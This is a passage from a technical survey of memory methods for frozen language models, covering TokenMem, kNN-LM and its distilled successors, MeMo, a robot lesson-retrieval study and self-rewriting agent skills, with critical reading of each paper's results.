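The positive results are doubtful too. The score ignores answers that the memory made worse, so a memory that changed answers at random would also score above zero. In five of the designs, the stored contents shrink by 5% every turn, so after 256 turns a fact keeps about two millionths of its original weight. Yet with 640 vectors those designs scored 8–10% on questions whose oldest supporting fact was at least 256 turns back. The memory can hardly have been recalling those facts. More recent turns may have helped with some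 questions, or a filled memory may have led the model to give answers in a more suitable form.

*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) describes the same six designs on GPT-2, with the same collapse at 64 vectors and the same recovery at 640. Its scores match the first study's to the second decimal place. Such close agreement is implausible, because GPT-2 is a different kind of model, about 24 times smaller, and the second study doesn't divide by the room for improvement as the first does. At least one set of figures is probably a mistake, so the two papers together count as one result at most.

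### When the stored fact contradicts the model

Sometimes the model already has an answer of its own and the stored fact disagrees with it. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, study this case and attribute the difficulty to the softmax. When a passage is in the prompt, its tokens share one fixed amount of attention with the rest of the text. If S_K is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the passage's tokens and S_X the sum for all the others, the passage gets a share of

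S_K / ( S_K + S_X )

With S_K at 20 and S_X at 80, the passage gets 20%, however important it is.

TokenMem gives the passage its own attention step with its own softmax, so the passage's attention weights always add up to 1. The frozen model processes the passage separately, producing the kind of vectors it normally handles, and its existing weight matrices turn these into keys and values. At every layer, a small matrix controls how much of the result is added. Only these matrices are trained. They start at zero and have 3 to 7 million parameters in total.

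Training first uses 50,000 questions about news that appeared after the models' original training, so that the passage is the only source of the answer. A second phase adds passages that support wrong answers and rewards the model for following them. The tests use the same kind of passage with new questions. For example, one passage states that petrol engines convert fuel into nuclear energy, and the model complies if it gives that answer.

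| Model | Follows a false science passage in the prompt, % | Same, TokenMem, % | Correct on news with a true passage in the prompt, % | Same, TokenMem, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 69.0 | 95.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 40.2 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1 | 83.5 | 96.6 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 91.7 | 69.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.9 | 47.5 | 95.1 | 80.0 |

TokenMem makes all five models follow false passages much more often on science questions, and four of the five on medical ones. But when Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B after only the first phase of training, it followed the false science passages 2.4% of the time, far below the 19.4% for plain text in the prompt and close to the 0.6% it scores by chance with no passage. The separate softmax was in place throughout, so it can't be what makes the model comply. Training on questions the model couldn't otherwise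 answer taught it to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it learned to override its own answers only when the training rewarded that.

The text baseline had no such training, because Yu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a model to obey passages in its prompt would give up the frozen weights. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the separate channel is needed. The researchers also compressed the prompt's passages to 64 tokens, while TokenMem could read up to 256. The false passages were 150 to 200 words long, so the compression may have removed some of the sentences the model was supposed to follow.

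When the passage was true, plain text in the prompt was more accurate than TokenMem for every model on all three question sets. With Llama on medical questions, TokenMem scored 54.7%, below the 68.8% that the model got with no passage at all. A hospital that needs a revised guideline to override what the model learned may accept that loss if it checks what goes into the store, because the model is trained to follow the stored text whether or not it is correct.

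## A nearest-neighbour datastore and the small models that replace it

The memories described so far give a frozen model extra input. Another approach leaves the input unchanged and corrects the model's next-token prediction using a second prediction from outside the model. This usually requires access to the model's output probabilities and often to its internal vectors.

### One stored pair for every token

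Most of this work starts from kNN-LM, a nearest-neighbour language model that Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. kNN-LM builds its datastore by running the frozen model once over a collection of text and saving a key-value pair at every position. The key is the model's last-layer vector for the text so far, which has 1,024 dimensions, and the value is the next token. A collection of 103 million tokens therefore gives 103 million pairs.

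At run time the model computes the same kind of vector for the new text, and software finds the 1,024 nearest keys. Each neighbour gives its stored token a weight of e^(−d), where d is the neighbour's distance, so close matches count most. The software then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The company moved its head office to" and the search returns only three neighbours.

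| Stored text | Next token | Distance | e^(−d) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the firm has moved its headquarters to" | Oslo | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| "the board then relocated to" | Oslo | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| "the bank opened a branch in" | Bergen | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The neighbours give "Oslo" a probability of 0.8. kNN-LM mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

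If λ is 0.25 and the model alone gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.1, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. If the model alone preferred "Stockholm", at 0.3, the combined probability of "Stockholm" is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, because none of the neighbours has it as the next token. The combined prediction is therefore "Oslo".

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, although the datastore held only text the model had already trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia scored 34.84 on books, and a datastore of books lowered this to 20.47. A model trained on books scored 11.89, so the datastore closed a little over 60% of the gap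 without any further training.

Khandelwal and colleagues found the largest gains on rare patterns such as names and facts. They argue that a model can recognise two similar contexts more easily than it can store in its weights what came after each of them. However, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieval by combining predictions from two of the model's internal vectors. A good part of the gain on familiar text therefore doesn't come from memory. They suggested replacing the datastore with trainable parameters, as later researchers did.

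### Better recall, no better reasoning

A language model with lower perplexity usually does better at other tasks. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether this holds for kNN-LM. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion weights a datastore of either 610 million tokens of general text or 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell whenever the datastore matched the test text.

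Scores tended to rise slightly on tasks that depend mostly on recognising patterns, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and mostly fell on tasks that require combining facts. With the general datastore, Llama 2 dropped from 14.8% to 12.1% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 41.8% to 38.3% on difficult science exam questions. Most of the drops were under one point, so Geng and colleagues' conclusion that the datastore significantly hurts reasoning is too strong. The evidence does support the weaker claim that better perplexity did not improve reasoning.

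The most informative test removed the search problem by ensuring that the correct answer was always among the neighbours that voted. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. The model still got about half the questions wrong.

One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1*, who match the question's wording so far. Each neighbour votes for a single next token, and adding up votes cannot combine facts.

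### What the datastore costs

A key of 1,024 numbers takes 2 KB at 16-bit precision, so 103 million of them take about 200 GB. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports that the model processed 3,847 tokens per second alone and 277 with the datastore, because the software has to search the whole collection again for every token. The 277 figure comes from searching compressed keys. Reading the full keys from disk to compute exact distances brought the speed below one token per second.

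The neighbours gave the correct token a higher probability than the model did only 39% of the time, so most of these searches made the prediction worse. kNN-LM still predicts better than the model overall because it gains more on the 39% than it loses on the rest. He and colleagues trained a small network to skip half of the searches, which nearly doubled the speed at the same perplexity. Together with a smaller datastore and shorter keys, this made kNN-LM up to six times faster, but still slower than the model alone.

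The problem grows with the model, since a 7-billion-weight model typically has internal vectors of 4,096 numbers. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) puts the datastore for 5 billion tokens at 40 TB, compared with 4 GB for a trained network that replaces it. However, the 40 TB is for uncompressed keys. The datastores that Geng and colleagues used work out at about 72 bytes per token, so 5 billion tokens would take about 360 GB, which is 90 times the size of the trained network rather than 10,000 times.

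### Training a small model to imitate the search

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory built two such networks in 2025, Memory Decoder and MLP Memory. Both do the searching in advance. Software looks up the neighbours for every position in the training text and saves the resulting votes, leaving out each position's own entry, which would give away the answer. A network then learns to produce the votes directly, by minimising

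β·KL( p_kNN ‖ p_memory ) + (1 − β)·( −log p_memory(next token) )

The KL divergence term, which also appears in the training of cartridges, pulls the network's prediction towards the neighbours' vote. The other term rewards the network for predicting the actual next token. After training, the system no longer needs the datastore. At run time it uses the same mixing formula as kNN-LM, with the network's prediction in place of the vote.

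Memory Decoder is a small transformer that processes the whole text in parallel with the frozen model. MLP Memory instead takes a single internal vector from the frozen model that summarises the text so far, and passes it through eight feed-forward layers without attention.

Cao and colleagues tested a Memory Decoder with 124 million weights on WikiText-103, pairing it with four sizes of GPT-2. Lower perplexity is better, and full domain training means further training of all of GPT-2's weights on the same text.

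| Frozen model | Alone | kNN-LM | LoRA | Full domain training | Memory Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 18.63 | 14.76 | 13.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 12.95 | 13.88 | 12.78 | 12.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 12.21 | 11.77 | 11.10 | 11.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.67 | 10.16 | 10.93 |

Memory Decoder is best for the two smaller models but loses to LoRA on GPT-2 XL, although Cao and colleagues write that it consistently beats the other methods that train few parameters. For the smaller models it also had an advantage over LoRA, because it learned from a datastore built with a GPT-2 XL already fine-tuned on the same text. Imitating the search does seem to help in itself. When Cao and colleagues instead mixed in an ordinary small GPT-2 trained on the text, GPT-2 small reached only 15.95.

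On clinical notes, financial news and refugee-law cases, a memory of 0.5 billion weights lowered the average perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.58 to 3.67, and a LoRA adapter of the same size lowered it to 4.38. Cao and colleagues also checked for forgetting on nine general language tasks. Full domain training cut the average score from 67.5 to 60.8, while Memory Decoder raised it to 69.8. About three-quarters of that rise comes from one set of 56 questions, where adding the memory produced nine more correct answers, so the safer conclusion is that Memory Decoder did no harm.

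MLP Memory has more direct evidence on facts. Wei and colleagues trained a version with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia for the frozen Mistral-7B and averaged the scores on five question-answering sets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 32.1 |
| Full domain training | 30.5 |
| LoRA | 32.3 |
| kNN-LM | 32.6 |
| Text retrieval | 33.4 |
| MLP Memory | 36.1 |

MLP Memory beats kNN-LM, the search it imitates, by 3.5 points, which is odd. Part of the reason may be that Wei and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task with MLP Memory but fixed it at 0.1 for kNN-LM. Wei and colleagues report that MLP Memory raised the HotpotQA score by 3.2 points, but *From Lookups to Lessons* found a rise of 1.1 when it repeated the comparison with the same frozen model.

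The speed advantage is clearer. MLP Memory makes the frozen model about 1.2 times slower, regardless of how much text the memory was trained on. With text retrieval, users wait 2.5 times longer for the first token than with MLP Memory.

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, the Shanghai group (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built a datastore of 207 billion entries and trained much larger memories on it, with up to 6.9 billion weights, using 256 GPUs. Pythia-410M, a small open model, averaged 29.9 on 17 benchmarks by itself and 37.3 with the largest memory. Pythia-12B averaged 37.2, and the small model and its largest memory together have 39% fewer weights than Pythia-12B.

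The comparison favours the memory, which began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, giving it about twice as much training as Pythia-12B. The memory is also 17 times the size of the model it serves, so it is really the main model, and we can learn little from the result about how much a small store can add to a large model.

### A router for each token

All of these systems mix in the memory with a fixed weight, although He and colleagues had found that most tokens don't need the memory. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate weight for each token. It is meant for the usual fine-tuning situation, in which a company has questions and answers from its field and wants a chat model to handle such questions. Its datastore holds only the answer tokens, and a memory with 8 billion parameters learns to imitate searches over that datastore.

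They then train the router, a two-layer network, with the frozen model and the memory fixed. At each token, the router receives internal vectors from both models and measures of how certain each model is, and it outputs a λ between 0 and 1. Its training data mixes questions from the field with general ones. The loss rewards correct predictions from the combined system, and a further term pushes λ up on questions from the field and down on general ones.

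The main test, Biology-Instructions, has 21 tasks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences, which ordinary chat models can hardly do. Wang and colleagues also ran five general tests, including the instruction-following test IFEval. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B:

| Method | Biology | IFEval | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 6.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 18.9 | 51.8 |
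| LoRA | 32.1 | 44.0 | 73.6 |
| Memory, λ fixed at 0.1 | 6.3 | – | 83.2 |
| Memory, λ fixed at 0.7 | 29.7 | – | 44.3 |
| Memory with router | 42.9 | 85.4 | 83.6 |

Without the router, the memory reduced general ability as much as full fine-tuning did, with less benefit. In one answer about the speed of seismic waves underground, λ averaged 0.20 on words such as "the" and "with", 0.43 on technical terms and 0.99 on numbers, so the numbers came almost entirely from the memory and most of the wording came from the frozen model.

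Wang and colleagues attached the same biology memory to four Qwen3 models with between 8 and 235 billion weights. The combined scores all fell between 42.1 and 42.9, which suggests that nearly all of the biology performance comes from the memory and almost none from the frozen model. In effect, MemSFT switches between the specialist memory and the general model within a sentence.

This affects the comparison with LoRA. The LoRA adapter stayed on during the general tests, although an operator could have switched it off, as in the SoftPrompt study. MemSFT's real advantage is that nobody has to sort the requests beforehand. However, it has to run a second model of 8 billion weights for every token, which adds more than half to the computation for Qwen3-14B.

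On a legal benchmark in ordinary language, LoRA and MemSFT both scored 56.5, but the general average fell to 69.7 with LoRA and stayed at 83.8 with MemSFT. Text retrieval was not a good substitute on the biology tasks, where the frozen model scored 12.2 with the 50 most similar training examples in its prompt.

### Learning a correction from retrieved text

The loss for Memory Decoder and MLP Memory doesn't include the frozen model's own prediction, so nothing in training discourages the memory from overriding a correct answer. *From Lookups to Lessons* addresses this with a system called ResMem, published in autumn 2026. It uses the same kind of feed-forward network as MLP Memory but trains it differently:

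1. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, a keyword search finds related passages.
2. The frozen Mistral-7B reads the passages and then the text. At every position, software saves the probabilities of its 64 most likely next tokens. This run is the teacher.
3. The same model reads the text again without the passages, and the software adds the memory's scores for the vocabulary to the model's own. Training adjusts the memory so that the combined prediction approaches the teacher's.

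This is context distillation, as in cartridges, but it produces one general network instead of a cache for each document. The memory learns only the difference that the retrieved text makes, so it has nothing to learn at positions where the model alone already agrees with the teacher. The search and the passages are not used at run time, and a coefficient γ sets the weight of the memory's scores.

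ResMem doesn't need a datastore of internal vectors for training. On a 1/64 sample of Wikipedia, this cut the files kept for building the teacher by 94.7%, from 602.0 GiB to 32.0 GiB. Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping 570 GiB of uncompressed keys. The nearest-neighbour method's other files, a 5 GiB compressed index and 27 GiB of saved predictions, also total 32 GiB. Searching only the compressed index, as He and colleagues did, would allow the full keys to be discarded with a small loss of accuracy, and ResMem would then save no storage. The saving also applies only to training, because the finished memories are the same size.

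On 38,627 questions from five sets, ResMem slightly raised mean F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 32.83% to 34.48%. Exact-match accuracy rose from 25.91% to 26.74%, or about eight more correct answers per thousand questions. The published F1 scores, averaged in the same way, are 33.7% for MLP Memory and 33.6% for LoRA.

The stronger result is that, with a single γ for all questions, ResMem spoiled 21% fewer right answers than MLP Memory. ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and spoiled 381 right ones, while MLP Memory corrected 633 and spoiled 482. ResMem's net gain was about twice as large.

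A nearest-neighbour vote tends to be far too certain. It put at least 95% of its weight on one token at 87% of positions, compared with 24% for the teacher that reads text and 22% for the frozen model alone. Suppose the frozen model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, while a memory trained on such votes gives the wrong one a probability of 1. If the memory's weight λ is 0.3, the right token ends up with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the wrong one with 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, so the memory flips an answer that a less certain memory would have left unchanged.

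The choice of teacher seems to matter more than the method of adding scores. When both kinds of memory learned from the same text-reading teacher, the additive memory led by only 0.117 points of F1 (95% interval −0.020 to 0.258), so the lead could be due to chance. The additive memory preserved more of the model's correct answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but corrected fewer of its mistakes (1.5% against 2.3%).

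The teacher, Mistral-7B with the passages in its prompt, did worse than Mistral-7B without them on the three open-domain sets, where exact matches fell from 30.0% to 24.5%. But the passages made the correct answers more probable on those sets, and ResMem learns from the teacher's probabilities, not its finished answers.

### Questioning a memory model in words

Every system above needs the frozen model's output scores, which companies often don't provide. MeMo ("Memory as a Model") needs only text. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a small language model on a collection of documents, and a larger frozen model then queries it. The documents are not available at run time.

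Training on raw documents tends to produce a model that can recite them but can't use the facts in them. Quek and colleagues therefore have another model, Qwen2.5-32B, turn the documents into questions and answers in five steps:

1. It extracts facts from each chunk of text, including facts that the text only implies.
2. It merges related pairs into questions that need several facts.
3. It checks that each pair makes sense without the document. A question such as "What did they propose?" needs rewriting, and it discards pairs that stay unclear.
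4. It writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name. A model trained on "Anna Berg founded Nordlys" often can't say who founded Nordlys, so the training data needs both directions.
5. It links documents, either because they give different clues about the same thing or because they describe different things with something in common.

Ten books and film scripts gave about 1.3 million pairs. The memory model, usually Qwen2.5-14B, trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the answers.

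The frozen model works in three stages at run time. Suppose the question is where the founder of a certain shipping company went to school. The frozen model would first break this into simple questions about the company and send each to the memory model. It would then use the replies to narrow the candidates to one person, sending follow-up questions if several remained. Finally, it would query the memory model about that person's schooling and write the answer. The memory model's replies are short pieces of text, so the compute needed per question doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

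Quek and colleagues compared MeMo with two strong retrieval systems. NV-Embed-V2 finds passages by embedding similarity, and HippoRAG2 also uses a graph of the links between passages. The frozen model was either Qwen2.5-32B or Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash. The last row shows the score when the frozen model receives exactly the right documents.

| Accuracy, % | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen | BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini | NarrativeQA, Qwen | NarrativeQA, Gemini | MuSiQue, Qwen | MuSiQue, Gemini |
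|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 56.1 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| MeMo | 54.2 | 66.7 | 26.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Right documents given | 79.7 | 88.3 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 73.0 |

BrowseComp-Plus has research questions that need evidence from several documents, NarrativeQA asks about whole books and scripts, and MuSiQue needs two to four steps of reasoning. MeMo roughly ties with the best retrieval system on BrowseComp-Plus and scores higher on the other two. With Gemini, it doubles the best retrieval score on NarrativeQA. The paper's text gives MeMo's MuSiQue score with Gemini as 58.7, not 60.2, and the lower figure would halve its lead on that benchmark.

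The comparison favours MeMo in two ways. Its scores come from its best training epoch, and the frozen model could question the memory over several rounds, whereas the retrieval systems gave it at most nine passages. Some of MeMo's lead may come from the questioning rather than the memory, so a retrieval system that answered the same series of simple questions would be a fairer comparison. Quek and colleagues also tested cartridges, which scored 0.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and at most 8.6% elsewhere. Cartridges did well on single documents, so these low scores probably reflect the difficulty of covering a large collection, or a poor setup.

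Doubling the collection with irrelevant documents lowered the retrieval systems' scores on BrowseComp-Plus and MuSiQue by five or six points, while MeMo's scores changed by less than two.

One of the most serious objections to MeMo is that its answers carry no source. The training pairs deliberately omit document identifiers so that the memory model can't use them as shortcuts. Quek and colleagues acknowledge that this may obscure where information came from. If the memory model gives a wrong date, neither the frozen model nor the user has a passage to check it against.

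Removing a single fact from MeMo is also much harder than removing it from a text store or a kNN-LM datastore. The fact may appear in dozens of pairs, some of which merge it with facts from other documents, and all of these pairs have shaped the same weights. The reliable way to remove it is to delete every affected pair and train again. The other trained memories in this section have the same problem, which storing knowledge outside the weights was supposed to solve.

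Adding facts also means either retraining the model or losing accuracy. Quek and colleagues split the NarrativeQA material into two halves, trained a memory model on each and merged the weights. This took a third less computation than training on the first half and then retraining on both, but accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. The merged model still beats every retrieval system on NarrativeQA with Gemini, but with Qwen it scores below both NV-Embed-V2 and HippoRAG2, contrary to the paper's claim that it beats them all. Both of those systems can add a new document without retraining.

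## One robot policy with and without retrieved lessons

Comparisons between trained memories and text stores usually change several things at once. For example, MeMo's memory model learned from rewritten questions and answers, while the retrieval systems searched the original documents. In *Externalise the Memory*, a study from Nikon's American research company, Tu (2026) tried to change only where a robot's experience is kept, putting the same past attempts either into the weights of the model that controls the robot or into that model's prompt.

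### The task, the teacher and the students

A simulated robot has to bring its left hand within 5 cm of a cube, typically starting about 20 cm away, while its right arm stays still. In each round, Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model that reads images and text, reasons about the scene and writes target coordinates, and ordinary control software moves the hand there. An attempt fails after 40 rounds, or after five rounds in a row without progress.

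The teacher is this model with a memory. After each attempt, it writes a short lesson about what happened. At the start of a new attempt, software compares the camera image and arm position with those of past attempts. It then adds the lessons from the most similar attempts to the prompt, along with each attempt's outcome and opening image. The model reached the cube in 49.3% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it.

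Tu then froze the store at 547 lessons and trained four students on the teacher's attempts. Each student is a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the same Gemma model, trained on the same 992 rounds labelled good and 1,799 labelled bad. The students first learned to imitate the good rounds, then trained on both sets to make good moves more probable and bad ones less so. They differ only in what they learned to write before the coordinates.

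### What the lesson store added

Every student made 100 attempts alone and 100 with the frozen store attached, always from the same 100 starting positions. The table gives the number of successes.

| Student learned to write, before the coordinates | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 53 |
| The teacher's reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| The gist of the retrieved lessons | 19 | 55 |
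| Both | 26 | 53 |
| (Base model, no adapter) | 22, in a separate run | 48 |

Tu tested memory in the weights by comparing the student trained on both kinds of text with the one trained on coordinates alone. The difference was one point, 26 against 25, with a 95% interval from −11 to +13.

Attaching the store to the student trained on reasoning, without changing its weights, raised its score from 15 to 49 successes in 100 attempts. Tu judged this gap by dividing it by its standard error, the amount such gaps typically vary by chance. The two runs combined succeeded in 32% of 200 attempts, so the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 × 2/100) = 0.066, and z = 0.34/0.066 = 5.15. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. This student had the lowest score without the store, but the other three gained 27, 28 and 36 points, so the benefit depends little on the choice of student.

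With the store attached, the base model scored 48 without an adapter and a student with an adapter scored 49, so the adapters added nothing detectable. The interval for the difference (base minus student) runs from −14.6 to +12.6 points, so a moderate contribution from the adapters remains possible.

The one-point result measures only the benefit of learning to write the lessons as well as the coordinates. The student trained on coordinates alone also learned from attempts that the teacher had made with lessons in its prompt, so training on the moves had already put that experience into its weights. For the total effect of training, the nearest baseline is the base model's 22 without lessons, though that run used different starting positions. The students scored between 15 and 26 without the store, which isn't clearly better.

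### Confirmatory results and a withdrawn claim

Tu pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses, comparisons and significance thresholds before training anything. Results of the planned tests are confirmatory, and the rest are exploratory. The exploratory results are weaker evidence because looking through enough comparisons will turn up a large difference by chance.

The one-point result for training and the 23-point lead for retrieval are both confirmatory. The 23-point lead (z = 3.36) compares the reasoning student with the store (49) to the student that was trained on both kinds of text and had no store (26). These two students also have different adapters. The 34-point comparison isolates retrieval better because the weights are identical, but it is exploratory because Tu had not registered it as a test.

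Tu had expected only a small gap between retrieval and training, because Tu thought training would make retrieval unnecessary. After seeing the first results, Tu preregistered the runs with the base model and the other three students. Tu correctly forecast that the three students would reach 45–55, but wrongly forecast that the base model would fall short of 49. Tu then dropped the advice to train competence into the weights and keep only the memory outside.

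Tu withdraws the claim that training puts the memory into the weights, but doesn't claim to have refuted it. The plan called for a gain of at least 10 points. With 100 attempts per student and a success rate near 25%, a gap has to reach 14.2 points to pass the registered threshold, so an observed gain of 10 would have failed. The test would have detected a true gain of 10 points only about one time in four. Tu calls this a flaw in the design.

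A simulator fault also reset the scene after 24 seconds without signalling the control program, so some long attempts continued with the cube in a new position. Counting only successes before the reset raises the 34-point gain to 36 and the 23-point gain to 29, which doesn't change any conclusion.

### The average correction and the one for this situation

To explain the results, Tu measured how far to one side of the hand the model placed its first target in each attempt. The teacher's first target averaged 10.6 cm to one side without memory, which Tu treats as a bias, and 7.1 cm to the same side with memory. The four students averaged between 7.1 and 8.2 cm, including the one that had learned only coordinates, so they had picked up the teacher's average correction from its moves. With the store attached, the reasoning student averaged 3.2 cm, and its first moves varied more, with a standard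 deviation of 6.5 cm compared with 3.5–4.5 cm for the students alone.

Tu concludes that training transfers the correction that is right on average, while retrieval supplies the one that suits the situation. Suppose, as a toy example, that half of all attempts start in situation A, where the model's first guess is already right, and half in situation B, where the guess is 12 cm off. The hand has to land within 5 cm of the cube in one move. A student that learns a single correction c minimises its squared error with the average, c = 6 cm.

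| Policy | Error in A | Error in B | Reaches the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, correction 0 | 0 cm | 12 cm | in A |
| Student with the average correction, 6 | 6 cm | 6 cm | never |
| Model that retrieves a lesson from the same situation | 0 cm | 0 cm | always |
| Student that learned to tell A from B | 0 cm | 0 cm | always |

Training on the average makes the model worse here, even though errors in opposite directions cancel and its average error falls to zero. If 80% of attempts started in B, the best single correction would be 9.6 cm, and the student would reach the cube in those attempts. Retrieval would then do better only if it found the right situation more than 80% of the time.

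The last row is the weak point in Tu's explanation. Tu writes that weights can only approximate a situation-dependent correction with a constant, but the student sees the camera image, and a network can learn to respond differently to different images. Learning "0 in A and 12 in B" requires enough examples of each situation and an adapter with enough capacity. Tu accepts this elsewhere in the paper, saying that either 992 good rounds or a rank-16 adapter may have been too little. By the third round of an attempt, the students' moves varied somewhat with the situation, but by then the students could also see the cube from a new position, so the cause is unclear.

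The explanation also leaves it unclear why the teacher, which retrieved lessons too, made first moves that resembled those of the students without the store rather than those of the student with it.

### Would any lessons have done?

Tu did not run the model with lessons chosen at random, so some of the gain may come from having any worked examples in the prompt. In runs Tu added later, the first move correlated with the correction each attempt needed when the store was attached (0.29 to 0.49), but not in any student without the store. However, an arbitrary past image with an account of what happened might also help the model translate what it sees into coordinates. The lessons always included both text and images, so their separate effects are also unknown.

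In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) ran the random control on another robot model, π0-FAST, which they had already trained to use retrieved examples. At each step, the model received four moments from expert demonstrations. Over 25 simulated tasks with 10 attempts each, it succeeded in 26.0% of attempts with random examples and in 36.8–40.4% with three methods that chose examples by similarity. Choosing by similarity therefore raised the success rate by 11 to 14 points, though only one of the three methods beat random selection reliably across tasks. They did not test the model without examples, so it isn't known whether the random ones helped.

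In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) test the distinction between average and situation-dependent knowledge more directly, using agents that operate phone apps. They split the agents' past experience into four kinds of item and put the same items either in the prompt or into LoRA weights. Button locations, which are nearly always the same, worked better in the weights, by 4.9 points. Procedures worked better in the prompt, by 4.2 points, as did facts about what must be true before an action works, by 4.1 points.

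Matching the notes to the current screen accounted for most of the prompt's advantage. When software retrieved the notes by the wording of the task alone, the gain from procedures fell from 5.2 points to 1.3. This supports Tu's account. However, copying every procedure eight times in the training data raised the gain from storing procedures in the weights from 1.0 to 4.4 points. This supports the objection to Tu's account, since the weights could absorb much of this knowledge with enough repetition.

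In this study, a lesson pairs a failed action with the one that later worked. Lessons did slightly better in the weights than in the prompt, by 1.5 points. Tu suggests that such lessons may be general rules that hold in any situation. But by Wu and colleagues' own measure, lessons depended on the situation almost as much as the facts that did better in the prompt. Lessons also recurred in unrelated tasks more often than any other kind of item, which is a more likely reason for the result.

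### A harder reaching task

Tu repeated the identical-weights comparison on a task where each arm has its own goal, scoring only the left arm. The student succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts without the store and 20 of 100 with it. The 95% interval for this six-point gain runs from −4.5 to +16.4 points, so the true gain could be zero or quite large. Tu had planned the test to detect gains of about 20 points.

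The store was also much smaller, with 100 lessons, about 28 of them from attempts where the left arm had reached its goal. The nine attempts that succeeded only with retrieval had started about 14 cm from the goal on average, whereas those that failed both with and without it had started about 22 cm away. Tu interprets this to mean that a lesson retrieved once, at the start, sets a better initial direction but can't help the arm finish a long movement.

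The study also covers only reaching. When Tu tried the same teacher on grasping, pushing and turning a knob, it never succeeded. The teacher located the objects correctly, but the control software knocked free objects away on contact and had no command for turning a knob. The study trained its students with only one LoRA rank and for one round. Other studies, with other tasks and more training, have found cases where trained weights do better.

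### Agents that rewrite their own lessons

The teacher's lessons stay as written, even if they turn out to be bad advice. Newer systems let a frozen model revise what it has stored. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) dates the practice of agents writing guidance for themselves to 2023, when models began recording reflections on their attempts. Agents now usually store this guidance as skills, which are folders with a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts that the model can run.

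*Memento-Skills* describes a system of this kind built on Gemini-3.1-Flash, whose weights stay fixed. It begins with five basic skills, such as searching the web, and learns from practice questions as follows:

1. A small trained search model picks a skill for the question, or the system writes a new one if nothing fits.
2. The model follows the skill and answers.
3. A judge compares the answer with the correct one.
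4. If the answer is wrong, the model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most to blame and rewrites its files. A skill that keeps failing gets a new design or a replacement.
5. The system tries the changed skill on an invented test case and restores the old version if it fails. It then attempts the question again.

The comparison system has the same loop but can't rewrite skills. On 342 held-out questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the full system scored 38.7% and the comparison system 17.9%. On GAIA, whose questions need web browsing and other tools, the scores were 66.0% and 52.3%. The GAIA test had only 65 questions, so that gap is about nine answers and could be chance. The full system also didn't use most of the skills it had improved in GAIA practice, because no test question was similar enough. Humanity's Last Exam has many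 questions per subject, so a biology skill could be reused.

Like fine-tuning, the system needs correct answers during practice, so its advantage is leaving the weights unchanged rather than needing less supervision. *Memento-Skills* shows that rewriting text helps a frozen model, but it includes no fine-tuned model for comparison, so it does not show that rewriting helps more than training would.

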